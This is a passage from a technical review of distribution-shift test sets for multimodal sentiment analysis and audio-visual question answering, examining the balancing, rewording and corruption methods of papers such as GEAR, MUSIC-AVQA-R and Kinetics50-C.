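The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns every clip to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its clips, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The result depends on the starting centres and on the units of measurement. If pitch is in hertz and most other measurements lie between 0 and 1, the clusters will depend almost entirely on pitch unless the builder rescales it. The builder also has to turn each sequence into a single vector of fixed length, for instance by averaging over time. Sun and colleagues don't say how they did this, or whether they clustered the test clips alone or together with the training clips.

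They used 100 audio clusters and 100 video clusters, and treated each cluster as one attribute of the clips. Within each cluster, they randomly deleted clips with the more common label until both labels were equally frequent. The first row below is their example, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Cluster | Positive, before | Negative, before | Positive, after | Negative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
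| A | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The better a cluster predicts the label, the more of its clips the method removes. Cluster C predicts the label perfectly, so the final set contains none of its clips.

For the combined set, the annealing search balances all words and all clusters at the same time, but it balances each one separately, so combinations can still predict the label. Suppose that in 100 clips, kind words occur in 25 positive and 25 negative clips, and so does a cheerful voice. Both features are balanced, but if 40 of the 50 clips in which words and voice match are positive, and 40 of the 50 in which they clash are negative, a model that only checks for a match gets 80% right. The combined set therefore shifts three modalities at once without targeting how they combine.

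### How many clips remain

Sun and colleagues do not report the sizes of the four sets, but the scores reveal them for MOSI. Each score is an average over three training runs, so on a set of N clips it must be a whole number of correct predictions divided by 3N. On the audio set with neutral clips left out, GEAR scores 84.31%, MAG-BERT 84.37%, Self-MM 83.66% and MISA 83.14%, while two multimodal models from 2022, CENet and CubeMLP, score 82.88% and 82.10%. All six scores fit N = 514, where they correspond to 1,300, 1,301, 1,290, 1,282, 1,278 and 1,266 correct predictions out of 1,542. The same reasoning gives the other sizes. All the scores fit except some of CLUE's.

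| MOSI test set | Clips | Without neutral clips | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 686 | 656 | 100% |
| Text | 343 | 324 | 50% |
| Audio | 540 | 514 | 79% |
| Video | 498 | 474 | 73% |
| Combined | 343 | 322 | 50% |

The text and combined sets have exactly half of the original clips, so the search probably splits the test set into two equal halves and keeps one. The audio and video sets have even sizes, as they must if both labels are equally frequent. The audio set keeps 26 of the 30 neutral clips and the video set keeps 24, about as expected if Sun and colleagues equalised the numbers of negative and non-negative clips and counted neutral clips as non-negative.

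MOSEI is too large for this method because many different set sizes would produce the same rounded scores, but its class counts still limit how large the audio and video sets can be. The code documentation for *Modulated Fusion using Transformer for Linguistic-Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (Delbrouck, Tits and Dupont, 2020) lists 1,350 negative and 3,312 non-negative test clips. A set with equal numbers of each can have at most 2,700 clips, so the audio and video sets must leave out at least 42% of the original test clips.

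### Scores on the four sets

The table shows percent accuracy on negative/positive classification. The gap is GEAR's score on the original test set minus its score on the shifted one, and the gain is its lead over the best earlier model on the same set.

| Dataset | Test set | GEAR | Gap | Best earlier model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSEI | Original | 85.88 | | 85.47 (MISA) | 0.41 |
| MOSEI | Text | 82.33 | 3.55 | 81.23 (MISA) | 1.10 |
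| MOSEI | Audio | 83.48 | 2.40 | 81.81 (CENet) | 1.67 |
| MOSEI | Video | 83.05 | 2.83 | 81.70 (MISA and CENet) | 1.35 |
| MOSEI | Combined | 81.22 | 4.66 | 79.60 (MISA) | 1.62 |
| MOSI | Original | 84.96 | | 84.81 (MAG-BERT and Self-MM) | 0.15 |
| MOSI | Text | 82.10 | 2.86 | 81.28 (CENet and CubeMLP) | 0.82 |
| MOSI | Audio | 84.31 | 0.65 | 84.37 (MAG-BERT) | −0.06 |
| MOSI | Video | 84.39 | 0.57 | 83.76 (Self-MM) | 0.63 |
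| MOSI | Combined | 82.09 | 2.87 | 80.54 (Self-MM) | 1.55 |

GEAR leads on seven of the eight shifted sets, each time by more than on the original test set. On the eighth, MOSI audio, it effectively ties with MAG-BERT, which made one more correct prediction over three runs. GEAR's largest gain on MOSI, on the combined set, is about five clips per run.

Sun and colleagues write that GEAR's performance decreases least, which is true on average over the four sets but not on every set. On MOSI text, CubeMLP loses 2.36 points and GEAR loses 2.86. On MOSI audio, MAG-BERT loses 0.44 and GEAR loses 0.65. GEAR's lead also depends on the scoring. On MOSEI text, it shrinks from 1.10 points to 0.08 under negative/non-negative classification, with CLUE second at 80.91%. CLUE corrects only for text, so this is one of the sets where it should do well.

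On MOSI, GEAR scores almost the same on the combined set as on the text set (82.09% and 82.10%). The two sets are the same size, so balancing the audio and video clusters as well as the words made no visible difference to GEAR's score. The other models score 0.3 to 1.3 points lower on the combined set than on the text set.

### Ablations, one modality at a time

GEAR trains two feature extractors for each modality, one called "biased" and one called "robust". The idea is that models learn shortcuts sooner than real evidence, so the biased extractor should concentrate on whatever is easy. If its prediction for a clip is off by e, the clip gets the weight

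2 / (1 + exp(e))

in the next update. The weight is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0.54 for an error of one point on the scale from −3 to 3, and 0.24 for an error of two. If the biased extractors come close to a clip's label, GEAR regards the clip as biased and gives it less weight in training the robust extractors, which make the final prediction. From a certain point in training, GEAR also swaps features, combining the robust features of one clip with the biased features of another.

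In the ablations, Sun and colleagues removed one part at a time. When they dropped the bias estimate for one modality, they tested on that modality's shifted set.

| Part removed | Tested on | MOSEI | MOSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias estimate for text | Text | 82.33 → 81.22 | 82.10 → 81.07 |
| Bias estimate for audio | Audio | 83.48 → 81.75 | 84.31 → 81.77 |
| Bias estimate for video | Video | 83.05 → 82.06 | 84.39 → 84.04 |
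| Lower weight for biased clips | Combined | 81.22 → 78.84 | 82.09 → 81.37 |
| Special loss for biased extractors | Combined | 81.22 → 79.88 | 82.09 → 80.12 |
| Swapping | Combined | 81.22 → 80.32 | 82.09 → 81.47 |

Removing any part of GEAR lowers the score, so each part contributes something. Sun and colleagues also conclude that GEAR can debias each modality, but these results do not show that. For audio, they would need to show that removing the audio estimate hurts performance more on the audio set than on the other sets. They report no results for the version without it on the text set, the video set or the original test set, so that version may be worse on all of them.

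On MOSI audio, GEAR without the audio estimate scores 81.77%, lower than all six earlier models, even though none of them corrects for audio. If the estimate only protected GEAR against audio shortcuts, removing it should bring GEAR down to about their level. The lower score suggests that removing the estimate also hurts GEAR in some other way. A table of all three ablated versions on all five test sets would settle the question and requires no further training.

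### The label prior moves too

If both labels are equally frequent in every cluster, they are also equally frequent in the whole set. Balancing by removal in this form therefore always sets the label prior to 50/50, whatever it was before. This alone can change a score. A model that is right on 90% of positive clips and 75% of negative ones scores

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 75% = 85.5%

when 70% of the clips are positive, and

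0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 75% = 82.5%

when half of them are. The model has lost three points without any spurious feature being involved.

In MOSEI, 71% of the test clips are non-negative, so the example is close to the real case. The effect can also be much larger. A text-and-audio model released by Delbrouck and colleagues gets 92% of the non-negative MOSEI clips right but 57% of the negative ones. Its accuracy is 82% on the original test set and would be about 75% on a random subset with equal numbers of negative and non-negative clips.

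Sun and colleagues report a weighted F1 score with each accuracy, but not accuracy by class. A class's F1 score combines the share of its clips that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. Weighted F1 averages the two classes' scores in proportion to class size. Since the class sizes are known, accuracy and weighted F1 together determine the model's accuracy on each class. On the original MOSEI test set (negative/non-negative), GEAR's 84.06% accuracy and 84.30% weighted F1 imply that it classifies about 78% of the negative clips and 86% of the non-negative clips correctly. If the two classes were the same size and nothing else changed, it should score about 82.3%.

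The table compares this kind of estimate with the reported scores on the audio and video sets.

| Model | Original MOSEI | Estimate for equal labels | Audio set | Video set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISA | 82.91 | 80.5 | 80.09 | 80.64 |
| MAG-BERT | 83.14 | 80.3 | 80.40 | 80.65 |
| Self-MM | 84.69 | 81.4 | 81.53 | 81.40 |
| CENet | 82.77 | 80.5 | 80.32 | 80.89 |
| CubeMLP | 83.38 | 80.4 | 80.65 | 81.05 |
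| GEAR | 84.06 | 82.3 | 82.45 | 82.51 |

CLUE is missing because its F1 exceeds its accuracy on the balanced sets, which is impossible with the usual weighting. The other six models' twelve scores all lie within about 0.6 points of the estimate and are slightly above it on average. The change in label prior can explain the whole drop on both sets. There is no sign that breaking the link between clusters and labels lowered any of these models' scores.

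GEAR's lead has the same explanation. On the original test set, it is 0.6 points behind Self-MM. When the labels are equally common, its estimated lead is 0.9 points, because it gets 78% of the negative clips right and Self-MM only 74%. Its actual lead is 0.9 points on the audio set and 1.1 on the video set. Spreading errors more evenly across labels is an advantage and may well come from GEAR's training method, but it is not evidence about audio or video shortcuts.

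By contrast, if labels in the text and combined sets are also about equally frequent, the six models score 0.9 to 1.9 points below the estimate on the text set and 2.4 to 3.3 points below it on the combined set. So these two sets do seem to lack something that the models use.

The negative/positive scores in the previous tables contain the same effect. When Sun and colleagues leave out the neutral clips, the two remaining classes are no longer equal, with negative clips in the majority on the audio and video sets. Positive clips are the larger class in training, so the prior shifts even further.

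MOSI behaves differently because its original test set is already fairly even, with 379 negative, 277 positive and 30 neutral clips. *Towards Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Debiasing via Bias Purification* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that positive clips are the largest group in MOSI's training data. Deleting mostly negative test clips therefore brings the test set's label distribution closer to that of the training data, which may be one reason GEAR's gaps on MOSI audio and video are below one point.

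#### A control with the same labels

The direct way to separate the two effects is a random subset of the original test set with the same label counts as the shifted set. For MOSI audio, where the implied counts are 270 negative, 244 positive and 26 neutral clips, the builder draws that many of each at random and ignores the clusters. Repeating the draw a thousand times gives an average and a spread. No model has to run again, because the predictions for all 686 clips already exist. The gap then splits into two parts:

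gap = (original − control) + (control − shifted)

The first part is the effect of the label prior, and the second is the effect of breaking the chosen correlation. For GEAR on MOSEI audio, with the estimate instead of a real control, the 1.6-point gap consists of 1.7 points from the label prior and −0.1 from the clusters.

A builder can also avoid the problem from the start by removing clips until each cluster has the same mix of labels as the whole test set, even if that mix is not 50/50. In MOSEI, a cluster with 10 negative and 10 non-negative clips would keep 4 negative and all 10 non-negative ones, which is close to the overall split of 29% negative and 71% non-negative. The cluster then no longer predicts the label, and the label prior stays the same, as in a pure correlation shift.

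Without one of these two precautions, a method can do well on a balanced set by predicting the rarer class more often. Some methods, such as Zhong and colleagues' CIDer, build in the right prior by assuming at test time that all classes are equally frequent, which is true of a balanced set by construction. Yang and colleagues subtract two predictions from the model's output: one for the average features of the whole training set, which represents the label prior, and one for a transcript containing only the supposedly uninformative words. Reporting results for each correction separately on a balanced set would show which one produces the gain.

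### What a cluster of faces stands for

Sun and colleagues use the link between blue backgrounds and positive labels to explain why the video set is needed. Equalising the labels in each cluster breaks such a link only if the clusters are related to backgrounds.

GEAR's audio and video features probably don't capture a clip's background. They come from Yu, Xu and colleagues (2021), *Learning Modality-Specific Representations with Self-Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, which says only that pretrained toolkits extracted them. But *M-SENA* (Mao, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), from largely the same group, describes the usual visual features in this field as facial landmarks, gaze and action units, which are coded movements of single face muscles. Zhong and colleagues name the tools behind their own features for the two datasets: COVAREP, which measures properties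 of the voice, and Facet, a commercial program for analysing faces. None of these features records background details such as wall colour, so a background could affect them only indirectly, for example through lighting that makes a face harder to track.

This also casts doubt on the case study in the GEAR paper, which concludes that a white background misled Self-MM. Self-MM very likely never received the background as input. In the case study, a smiling woman sits in front of a white background, and Self-MM predicts a negative label while GEAR predicts a positive one. Sun and colleagues checked the MOSI training videos by hand and found 35 with a white background, 22 of them mostly negative and 13 mostly positive. This is weak evidence of a link between background and label. If a coin toss decided whether each of the 35 videos was positive or negative, a split at least this uneven would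 occur about 18% of the time.

If the features describe faces, some clusters will consist of smiling people. Smiling people mostly get positive labels because the raters watched the videos, so a speaker's expression is part of what the label measures. Suppose such a cluster has 8 positive and 2 negative clips. Balancing leaves 2 of each, so a smile no longer predicts the label. A model that correctly uses a smile as a sign of approval drops from 80% to 50% accuracy on these clips, just as the one-word model did with "movie". K-means cannot distinguish the two cases because it groups clips by similarity, without information about why they share a label.

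Text has the same difficulty, although we can at least read the words. Yang and colleagues treat the link between "good" and positive labels as spurious, because a model may rely on the word in sentences where the speaker doesn't mean it. Most people would call "good" evidence of a positive opinion, even though the rest of the sentence sometimes overrides it. The text set balances all words, so it removes the correlation with labels for "good" as well as for "movie", and a drop of a point or two beyond the effect of the label prior could come from either.

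Clusters could also correspond to individual speakers. MOSI has 93 videos, nearly as many as there are clusters, and clips from one video show the same face from the same angle. If each cluster is roughly one person, balancing gives every test speaker equal numbers of positive and negative clips. This doesn't break a shortcut, because a model that never saw these speakers in training cannot have learned which of them tend to be negative.

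On MOSI, many clusters may have uneven labels only by chance. The average cluster contains fewer than 7 of the 686 test clips. In a cluster of 7 with random labels, one label leads by at least 5 to 2 about 45% of the time. Balancing 100 equal clusters of 7 would delete about a third of the clips even if the features had nothing to do with sentiment. Sun and colleagues apparently deleted 21% for audio and 27% for video. Clusters of unequal size would lose fewer clips by chance, so these figures don't rule out a real link between features and sentiment, but they aren't evidence of one either.

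Another reason to expect small effects is that the models do not depend much on these features, so they lose little when the face stops being informative. In Mao and colleagues' experiments on MOSI, replacing action units with facial landmarks changed the accuracy of four models by at most 1.3 points. Replacing BERT's text features with older word vectors lowered the accuracy of three of them by between 6 and 9 points.

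Three checks would tell a builder much more about what such a set measures:

- Watch a dozen clips from each of the largest clusters, write down what they have in common, and count how many speakers they come from.
- Give each test clip the most common training label of its cluster and see how often this is right. If it's no better than always choosing the majority class, the clusters offer no shortcut that a model could have learned.
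- Cluster what the set is supposed to be about. For backgrounds, this means hiding the speaker and computing features from the rest of the frame. Such a set is only useful for models that receive whole frames, as many newer video models do.

The second check also suggests a better rule for deletion. The builder should choose clusters whose labels are uneven in the training data, because a model could have learned to link those clusters to particular labels. The builder should then balance the labels within those clusters in the test set.

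### Balancing compared with reversing

A balanced set removes a correlation, while a reversed set flips its direction. In the earlier example with "movie", a model's performance drops half as much on the balanced set as on the reversed set, whether it relies on the word entirely or only partly. Balanced sets are therefore less sensitive, and with only a few hundred clips, noise can easily hide the effect of a weak shortcut.

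However, they have an advantage when a method overcorrects. The partly reliant model from that example is right on 95% of the clips where the word helps and 60% of those where it misleads. A second model has overcorrected and treats "movie" as a sign of a positive opinion, so it is right on 60% of the first group and 95% of the second.

| Model | Random test | Balanced test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
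| Relies on the word | 88% | 77.5% | 67% |
| Overcorrects | 67% | 77.5% | 88% |

The second model scores very well on the reversed test, although it depends on the word as much as the first does. This dependence gives it no advantage on the balanced test. But both models get the same balanced score, so that score does not show in which direction a model errs, or whether the word causes its errors at all.

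If the builder can only delete clips, reversing the link also removes more of them than balancing does. The random test in the example has 200 clips, and the word is misleading in 40 of them. A balanced set keeps these 40 and 40 of the others, or 80 in total. A reversed set with an 80/20 link in the opposite direction keeps the same 40 but only 10 of the others, or 50 in total. With a link this strong, reversing a test set as small as MOSI's would leave about 170 clips.

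When the feature is a single word or cluster, the builder can keep every clip and split the original test set into clips where the feature points to the right label and clips where it misleads. Reporting accuracy on both groups for each label keeps label frequencies from affecting the comparison and directly shows the difference between the two models in the table. Readers can use these figures to calculate the score for a balanced set, a reversed set or any mix in between. Deletion is more useful when the builder wants to break hundreds of correlations at once, since a clip can then contain one word that helps and another that misleads.

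## Rewording test questions and separating rare answers from common ones

Rewording the questions keeps every test example, unlike removing examples to balance the set. MUSIC-AVQA-R, the set of questions about musical performances from *Look, Listen, and Answer*, shifts only the text.

### What the question alone gives away

*Learning to Answer Questions in Dynamic Audio-Visual Scenarios* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the underlying benchmark, MUSIC-AVQA. They collected 9,288 videos featuring 22 kinds of instruments, and annotators wrote about five questions per video, each by filling in one of 33 templates. Every answer comes from a list of 42 possible answers. Each of the nine question types combines the input a model needs (audio, video or both) with a task, such as counting instruments, locating them or comparing their loudness.

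The questions in the benchmark use only 93 different words. Dehdashti (2026), in *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B*, counted about 2,800 distinct questions among the roughly 46,000, so the average question occurs about 16 times. A model can therefore learn the usual answer to each question and ignore the video. For instance, if most training questions with "Is" and "playing" have the answer "yes", the model can answer "yes" whenever those words occur. *Look, Listen, and Answer* reports that STG, the model Li and colleagues built for the benchmark, scores 54.09% when it receives only the question. With the video and sound, STG scores 71.52%.

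### Twenty-five versions of each question

The researchers used QuillBot, a commercial paraphrasing tool, to produce 25 versions of each of the 9,129 test questions. Three students then voted on every version, and a version entered the test set if at least two of them approved it.

| Votes in favour | Versions | In the test set? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 164,219 | Yes |
| 2 | 47,353 | Yes |
| 1 | 7,481 | No |
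| 0 | 9,172 | No |

This leaves 211,572 questions with a vocabulary of 465 words. The paper reports an acceptance rate of 92.4%, although the rate calculated from the votes is 92.7%. The questions all come from the same 9,129 originals, so they do not provide 23 times as much evidence.

The paper also reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.839 as a sign of exceptionally high quality. Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

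kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported figure matches the observed agreement rather than kappa. According to the vote counts, two annotators picked at random from the three agree on 84.0% of the versions. But the annotators approved 87% of what they read, and two people who each approved 87% at random would agree 77% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.840 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772) = 0.30, which is much weaker agreement than a kappa of 0.84.

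The paper's examples include reworded questions that should have failed. One original question asks which instrument sounds at the same time as the pipa, a Chinese lute. Of the 16 rewordings shown, six ask for a musical piece, work or composition, but the stored answer is still an instrument. This breaks the rule that a shifted test set must keep the original labelling. A model that chooses from the 42 answers may still get such a question right, because the list contains no compositions, but a model that writes its own answer could reasonably reply with a title. One example does not show how common the problem is, but a builder could estimate this by having people answer a few hundred reworded questions without seeing the originals, then comparing their answers with the stored ones.

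Rewording can also make a question easier. The templates contain odd English such as "the leftest instrument", and a paraphrasing tool tends to produce more natural sentences. *FortisAVQA and MAVEN*, an extended version of the same paper, reports that three large models that had not trained on the benchmark did better on the reworded questions: Qwen2.5-VL rose from 50.1% to 57.1%, VITA from 45.4% to 48.7%, and GPT-4o from 54.1% to 56.1%. The paper attributes this to the robustness of large models, but clearer questions could also explain it. The two smaller increases could be chance, since the scores come from samples of 933 original and 2,123 reworded questions.

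Unlike questions with typing errors, paraphrases are normal sentences, so a model that handles English well can match them to the original question. If "yes" is the usual answer to that question, it is also the usual answer to every rewording. A good score on reworded questions therefore shows that a model does not depend on the exact words of the templates, but the model may still be defaulting to the usual answer. Separating rare answers from common ones is meant to detect this.

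### The head and tail rules

The rules come from GQA-OOD, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) built it from an existing dataset, GQA, in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them to?* A model can often guess that a rose is red without looking at the photograph, so questions about blue roses are a better test of whether it looks.

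Kervadec and colleagues first put questions about the same thing into one group, such as questions about the colour of roses. They then measure how evenly the answers in each group are distributed. If p_i is the share of answer i and the group has N different answers, the normalised entropy is

−Σ p_i log(p_i) / log(N)

A group's normalized entropy equals 1 if all its answers are equally common and approaches 0 if one answer accounts for nearly everything. Kervadec and colleagues keep only groups below 0.9, since no answer is rare in an evenly distributed group. In these groups, an answer belongs to the tail if its count is at most 1.2 times the average count per answer, and to the head otherwise.

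Take a group of 100 questions with five different answers:

| Answer | Count | Contribution to the entropy | Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.347 | Head |
| B | 25 | 0.347 | Head |
| C | 12 | 0.254 | Tail |
| D | 8 | 0.202 | Tail |
| E | 5 | 0.150 | Tail |

The contributions add up to 1.299. Dividing by log(5) = 1.609 gives 0.81, so the group stays in. The average count is 20 and the threshold is 24, so A and B are in the head. A model that always answers A scores 50% overall, 67% on the head and 0% on the tail.

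Both cut-offs are empirical choices, and the split can be sensitive to them. With a multiplier of 1.3, the threshold in the example would be 26, B would move to the tail, and the tail would grow from 25 questions to 50. Groups in the GQA-OOD test set are small, with 2,796 questions in 471 groups, so chance partly determines which answers count as rare.

Kervadec and colleagues checked the measure by training the same model on a balanced and an unbalanced version of the GQA training data. Overall accuracy was nearly the same (60.7% and 59.8%), but tail accuracy was 45.4% with balanced training and 41.9% with unbalanced training. This relative difference grew from 8% to 26% as they restricted the tail to rarer answers. They also tested a model that receives a correct list of the objects in the picture instead of the picture, and its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. So other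 models may do worse on rare answers partly because they fail to recognise what is in the picture and fall back on a common answer.

The bias-correction method LM raised a model's score on the re-split benchmark VQA-CP from 40.1% to 52.0% but lowered its tail accuracy on GQA-OOD from 42.1% to 32.2%. Two other methods also lowered tail accuracy. A method can gain points on VQA-CP by avoiding the common answer, but on the GQA-OOD tail it also has to find the right rare answer, without as regular a pattern to exploit.

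### Nine groups are too few

MUSIC-AVQA-R applies these rules to the nine question types instead of to hundreds of narrow groups. One type can contain several templates with quite different answers. For example, the answer to some audio-visual location questions is "yes", while the answer to others is "congas". An answer can therefore be rare for the type but common for the question.

Suppose a type contains 100 yes/no questions and 20 questions that ask for an instrument:

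| Question | Answer | Count | Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Yes | 60 | Head |
| Yes/no | No | 40 | Head |
| Which instrument? | Piano | 16 | Tail |
| Which instrument? | Cello | 4 | Tail |

The normalised entropy is 0.79 and the threshold is 36. A model that ignores the video and gives the most common answer to each kind of question gets 60% on the head and 80% on the tail, so high tail accuracy here is not evidence that a model uses the images or sound.

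When a question type has only two answers, the 1.2 rule can put both in the tail. It would do so for the existential questions, such as whether an instrument is always playing, so *Look, Listen, and Answer* adds a rule that assigns the more frequent of two answers to the head. This gives 13,311 head questions with the answer "yes" and 11,738 tail questions with the answer "no". The normalised entropy of these questions is 0.997, so the 0.9 cut-off should have excluded them, but all nine question types are in the test set.

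*FortisAVQA and MAVEN* keeps the same 211,572 questions but replaces the fixed multiplier. The head is now the most common fraction k of the answers, where k is the smallest fraction for which those answers cover at least 1 − k of the questions. In the example with five answers, k is 0.4, because the two most common answers cover 75% of the questions, more than the required 60%. The head is again A and B. This rule always finds a head, even when the counts are similar, but the remaining answers are then not rare. In FortisAVQA, about 42% of the tail consists of existential and comparative questions, where the less common answer accounts for 44% to 49% of the questions of its type.

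For such questions, the difference between head and tail accuracy mostly reflects whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no". GPT-4o, which received images and text but no sound, got 44% of the existential head questions right and 87% of the tail questions. It probably said "no" too often, so its higher tail score does not show robustness to rare answers.

A builder can avoid both problems by grouping questions by template and applying the 0.9 cut-off. MUSIC-AVQA v2.0, an extension of the original benchmark, also works at the template level but adds data instead of grouping it. *Music Audio-Visual Question Answering Requires Specialized Multimodal Designs* (You, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the extension's builders balanced 15 templates until no answer made up more than 60% of a yes/no template or 50% of a template with more possible answers. This limits what a model can gain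 from guessing, but it took more than 1,000 new videos and about 8,000 new questions.

### Scores on MUSIC-AVQA-R

The model in *Look, Listen, and Answer* uses a correction called MCCD. During training, three extra classifiers each receive only one input (the question, the audio or the video), and the training objective pushes the full model's predictions away from theirs. The model scores 66.95% on the whole reworded set, 72.24% on the head and 59.39% on the tail. For the earlier models, the paper reports head and tail accuracy by question type, and the table shows two of the types that need both sound and video. The figures for three newer models, TSPM, QA-TIGER and AV-Master, come from *AV-Master* (2025).

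| Model | Standard test | Reworded test | Gap | Counting, head / tail | Location, head / tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNLSTM (no video) | 60.34 | 54.12 | 6.22 | 62.69 / 7.23 | 46.66 / 57.30 |
| MCAN (no audio) | 65.49 | 57.27 | 8.22 | 64.76 / 25.28 | 46.11 / 61.61 |
| STG | 71.52 | 52.80 | 18.72 | 48.31 / 8.41 | 35.35 / 40.49 |
| LAVisH | 73.76 | 57.63 | 16.13 | 49.88 / 14.87 | 41.76 / 41.20 |
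| Model with MCCD | 72.20 | 66.95 | 5.25 | 70.12 / 39.83 | 55.15 / 82.23 |
| TSPM | 76.79 | 66.30 | 10.49 | 77.09 / 38.64 | 42.24 / 57.37 |
| QA-TIGER | 77.62 | 67.99 | 9.63 | 76.70 / 33.55 | 48.22 / 64.65 |
| AV-Master | 78.51 | 71.19 | 7.32 | 80.18 / 35.28 | 55.39 / 77.41 |

The score gap between the standard and reworded tests comes almost entirely from the wording, because the mix of questions and answers hardly changes. Rewording also changes how the models rank, with LAVisH beating the model with MCCD by 1.6 points on the standard test but trailing it by 9.3 points on the reworded one.

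Most of this lead probably comes from how the models process questions rather than from the correction. Without the part that pushes the predictions apart, the model still scores 64.80%, 7.2 points above LAVisH. STG's text encoder is trained on the benchmark's own questions, so most of the 465 words in the reworded set were absent from its training. The model with MCCD starts from VisualBERT, which was pretrained on text and images. AV-Master also uses a pretrained text encoder and reaches 71.19% without a correction of this kind. However, unfamiliar words cannot explain everything, because FCNLSTM processes questions in a similar way to STG and loses only 6 points, though from a much lower score.

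The correction doesn't seem to target rare answers either. Removing the same part lowers head accuracy by 2.15 points and tail accuracy by 2.14. If the correction mainly stopped the model from guessing common answers, it should improve tail accuracy more than head accuracy.

Counting questions divide well into common answers (the head) and rare ones (the tail). FCNLSTM, which receives the music but no video, gets 63% of the common numbers right and only 7% of the rare ones. On location questions, it does better on the tail than on the head. It has no visual information about where anyone is sitting, so a likely reason is that this question type mixes different templates.

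Head questions are also reworded, so head accuracy only roughly approximates in-distribution accuracy. Scoring the models on the original head and tail questions as well would give four accuracy scores per model, without further training. Comparing these scores would show how much of a low tail score comes from the rare answer and how much from the paraphrase.

### Nearly equal scores in 2026

In August 2026, Dehdashti reported much higher scores for Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B. The model connects Whisper, a speech-recognition encoder, to the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, and receives the questions as synthetic speech. Dehdashti trained it on 8,000 question–answer pairs. About a fifth of the original videos were no longer available, so the standard test covered 7,402 questions. For MUSIC-AVQA-R, Dehdashti drew 3,000 head and 3,000 tail questions at random from the remaining videos.

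| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard questions | 97.3% |
| Reworded, head | 96.5% |
| Reworded, tail | 95.6% |

Rewording the questions lowers this model's accuracy very little, and the model rarely defaults to the most common answer for a question type. Its tail accuracy on audio-visual counting is 97.4%, whereas the tail accuracy of a model that relied on common answers would drop sharply, as FCNLSTM's does on counting. The remaining 0.9-point difference between head and tail accuracy is partly due to a different mix of question types. Dehdashti estimates that the difference would be 0.3 to 0.6 points with the same mix.

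Dehdashti describes the head and tail as frequent and rare phrasings, but the benchmark defines them as frequent and rare answers. The scores therefore do not show that the model handles unusual wording as well as common wording. They also come from a single training run, and a gap of one or two points is small given that three runs scored between 91.6% and 99.1% on the standard test.

The larger limitation is that the audio and video were not shifted. A model that had learned to associate a certain kind of concert hall with the answer "violin" could use this link just as well on reworded questions. Li and colleagues split the question–answer pairs at random, with about five pairs per video, so nearly every test video should also appear in the full training set with a different question. A model may recognise a performance from training and reuse what it learned there.

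Dehdashti's ablations suggest that the videos reveal a lot about the answers. Without the music or the question, the model had only eight video frames and the instruction to answer the question, yet it got 53.7% right. In the same test, it reached 79.4% on audio comparison questions. Dehdashti suggests that it relied on frequent answers or on links between what is visible and the label. With the question but no music, it scored 77.2%, 20 points less than with all inputs. The model clearly uses the music, but these results don't show whether it would understand music from other recordings.

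Training on the benchmark also greatly raises the score of another model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) reports 64.5% for the base model on the full standard test. In Dehdashti's experiments with spoken questions, the model's score rose from 56.8% to 80.9% after training on the same 8,000 pairs. Some of that increase surely reflects real skill at the task, but some may come from regularities in this collection of videos, which MUSIC-AVQA-R leaves in place.

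An easy check would be to split the test questions by whether their video also appears in the training data. Because Dehdashti used only 8,000 training pairs, several thousand test questions should use videos the model never trained on. If accuracy on those questions were also about 97%, recognising familiar performances could not explain the result. A stronger test would use new performers, rooms and recording equipment.

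## Corrupting video, audio and text, alone and together

Rewording changes only the question. To shift the recordings, a builder can corrupt the test inputs and run the same trained model on the clean and corrupted versions of every example. Each example then serves as its own control, and the label prior stays the same as long as the builder keeps all the examples.

### The main sets

Two widely used corrupted test sets, Kinetics50-C and VGGSound-C, come from the work that introduced READ, a method published in 2024. Kinetics50-C contains YouTube clips of human actions in 50 classes, and VGGSound-C contains everyday events with sound in 309 classes. In these sets, either the video or the audio is corrupted. *Representation Editing for Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Wu and Yang, 2026) also reports scores for all 90 pairings of a video corruption with an audio corruption.

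*AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) corrupts video and audio together in matched pairs, such as rain on the frames with the sound of rain. *OpenVNA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a toolkit for corrupting sentiment and intention data. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) corrupts the image, the text or both for models that answer questions about images. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCEval, a test that corrupts one or more of the inputs to models that take text, video and audio together.

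| Set | Clean test data | Corruptions | Severity levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics50-C and VGGSound-C | 2,466 and 14,046 clips | 15 for video, 6 for audio | 5 |
| AVRobustBench | Four datasets with 205 to 16,742 clips | 15 matched pairs | 5 |
| OpenVNA | MOSI, MOSEI, SIMS v2 (Chinese sentiment clips) and MIntRec (intentions) | 15 techniques for text, audio and video | A continuous range for each type of noise |
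| Oh and colleagues | LLaVA-Bench COCO, 90 questions about photographs | 2 for images, 2 for text | 3 for images, 2 for text |
| SCEval | 273 questions from Social-IQ, OmniBench and VALOR | 4 for text, 7 for video, 3 for audio | 4 |

The corruptions themselves are similar from set to set:

- Video: sensor noise, blur from poor focus or motion, snow, frost, fog, changed brightness or contrast, blocked regions, and compression.
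- Audio: white noise, traffic, crowds, rain, thunder, wind, echo, muffling, and muted or missing stretches.
- Text: typing errors, synonyms and other replaced words, missing or shuffled words, and speech-recognition errors.

### Severity levels

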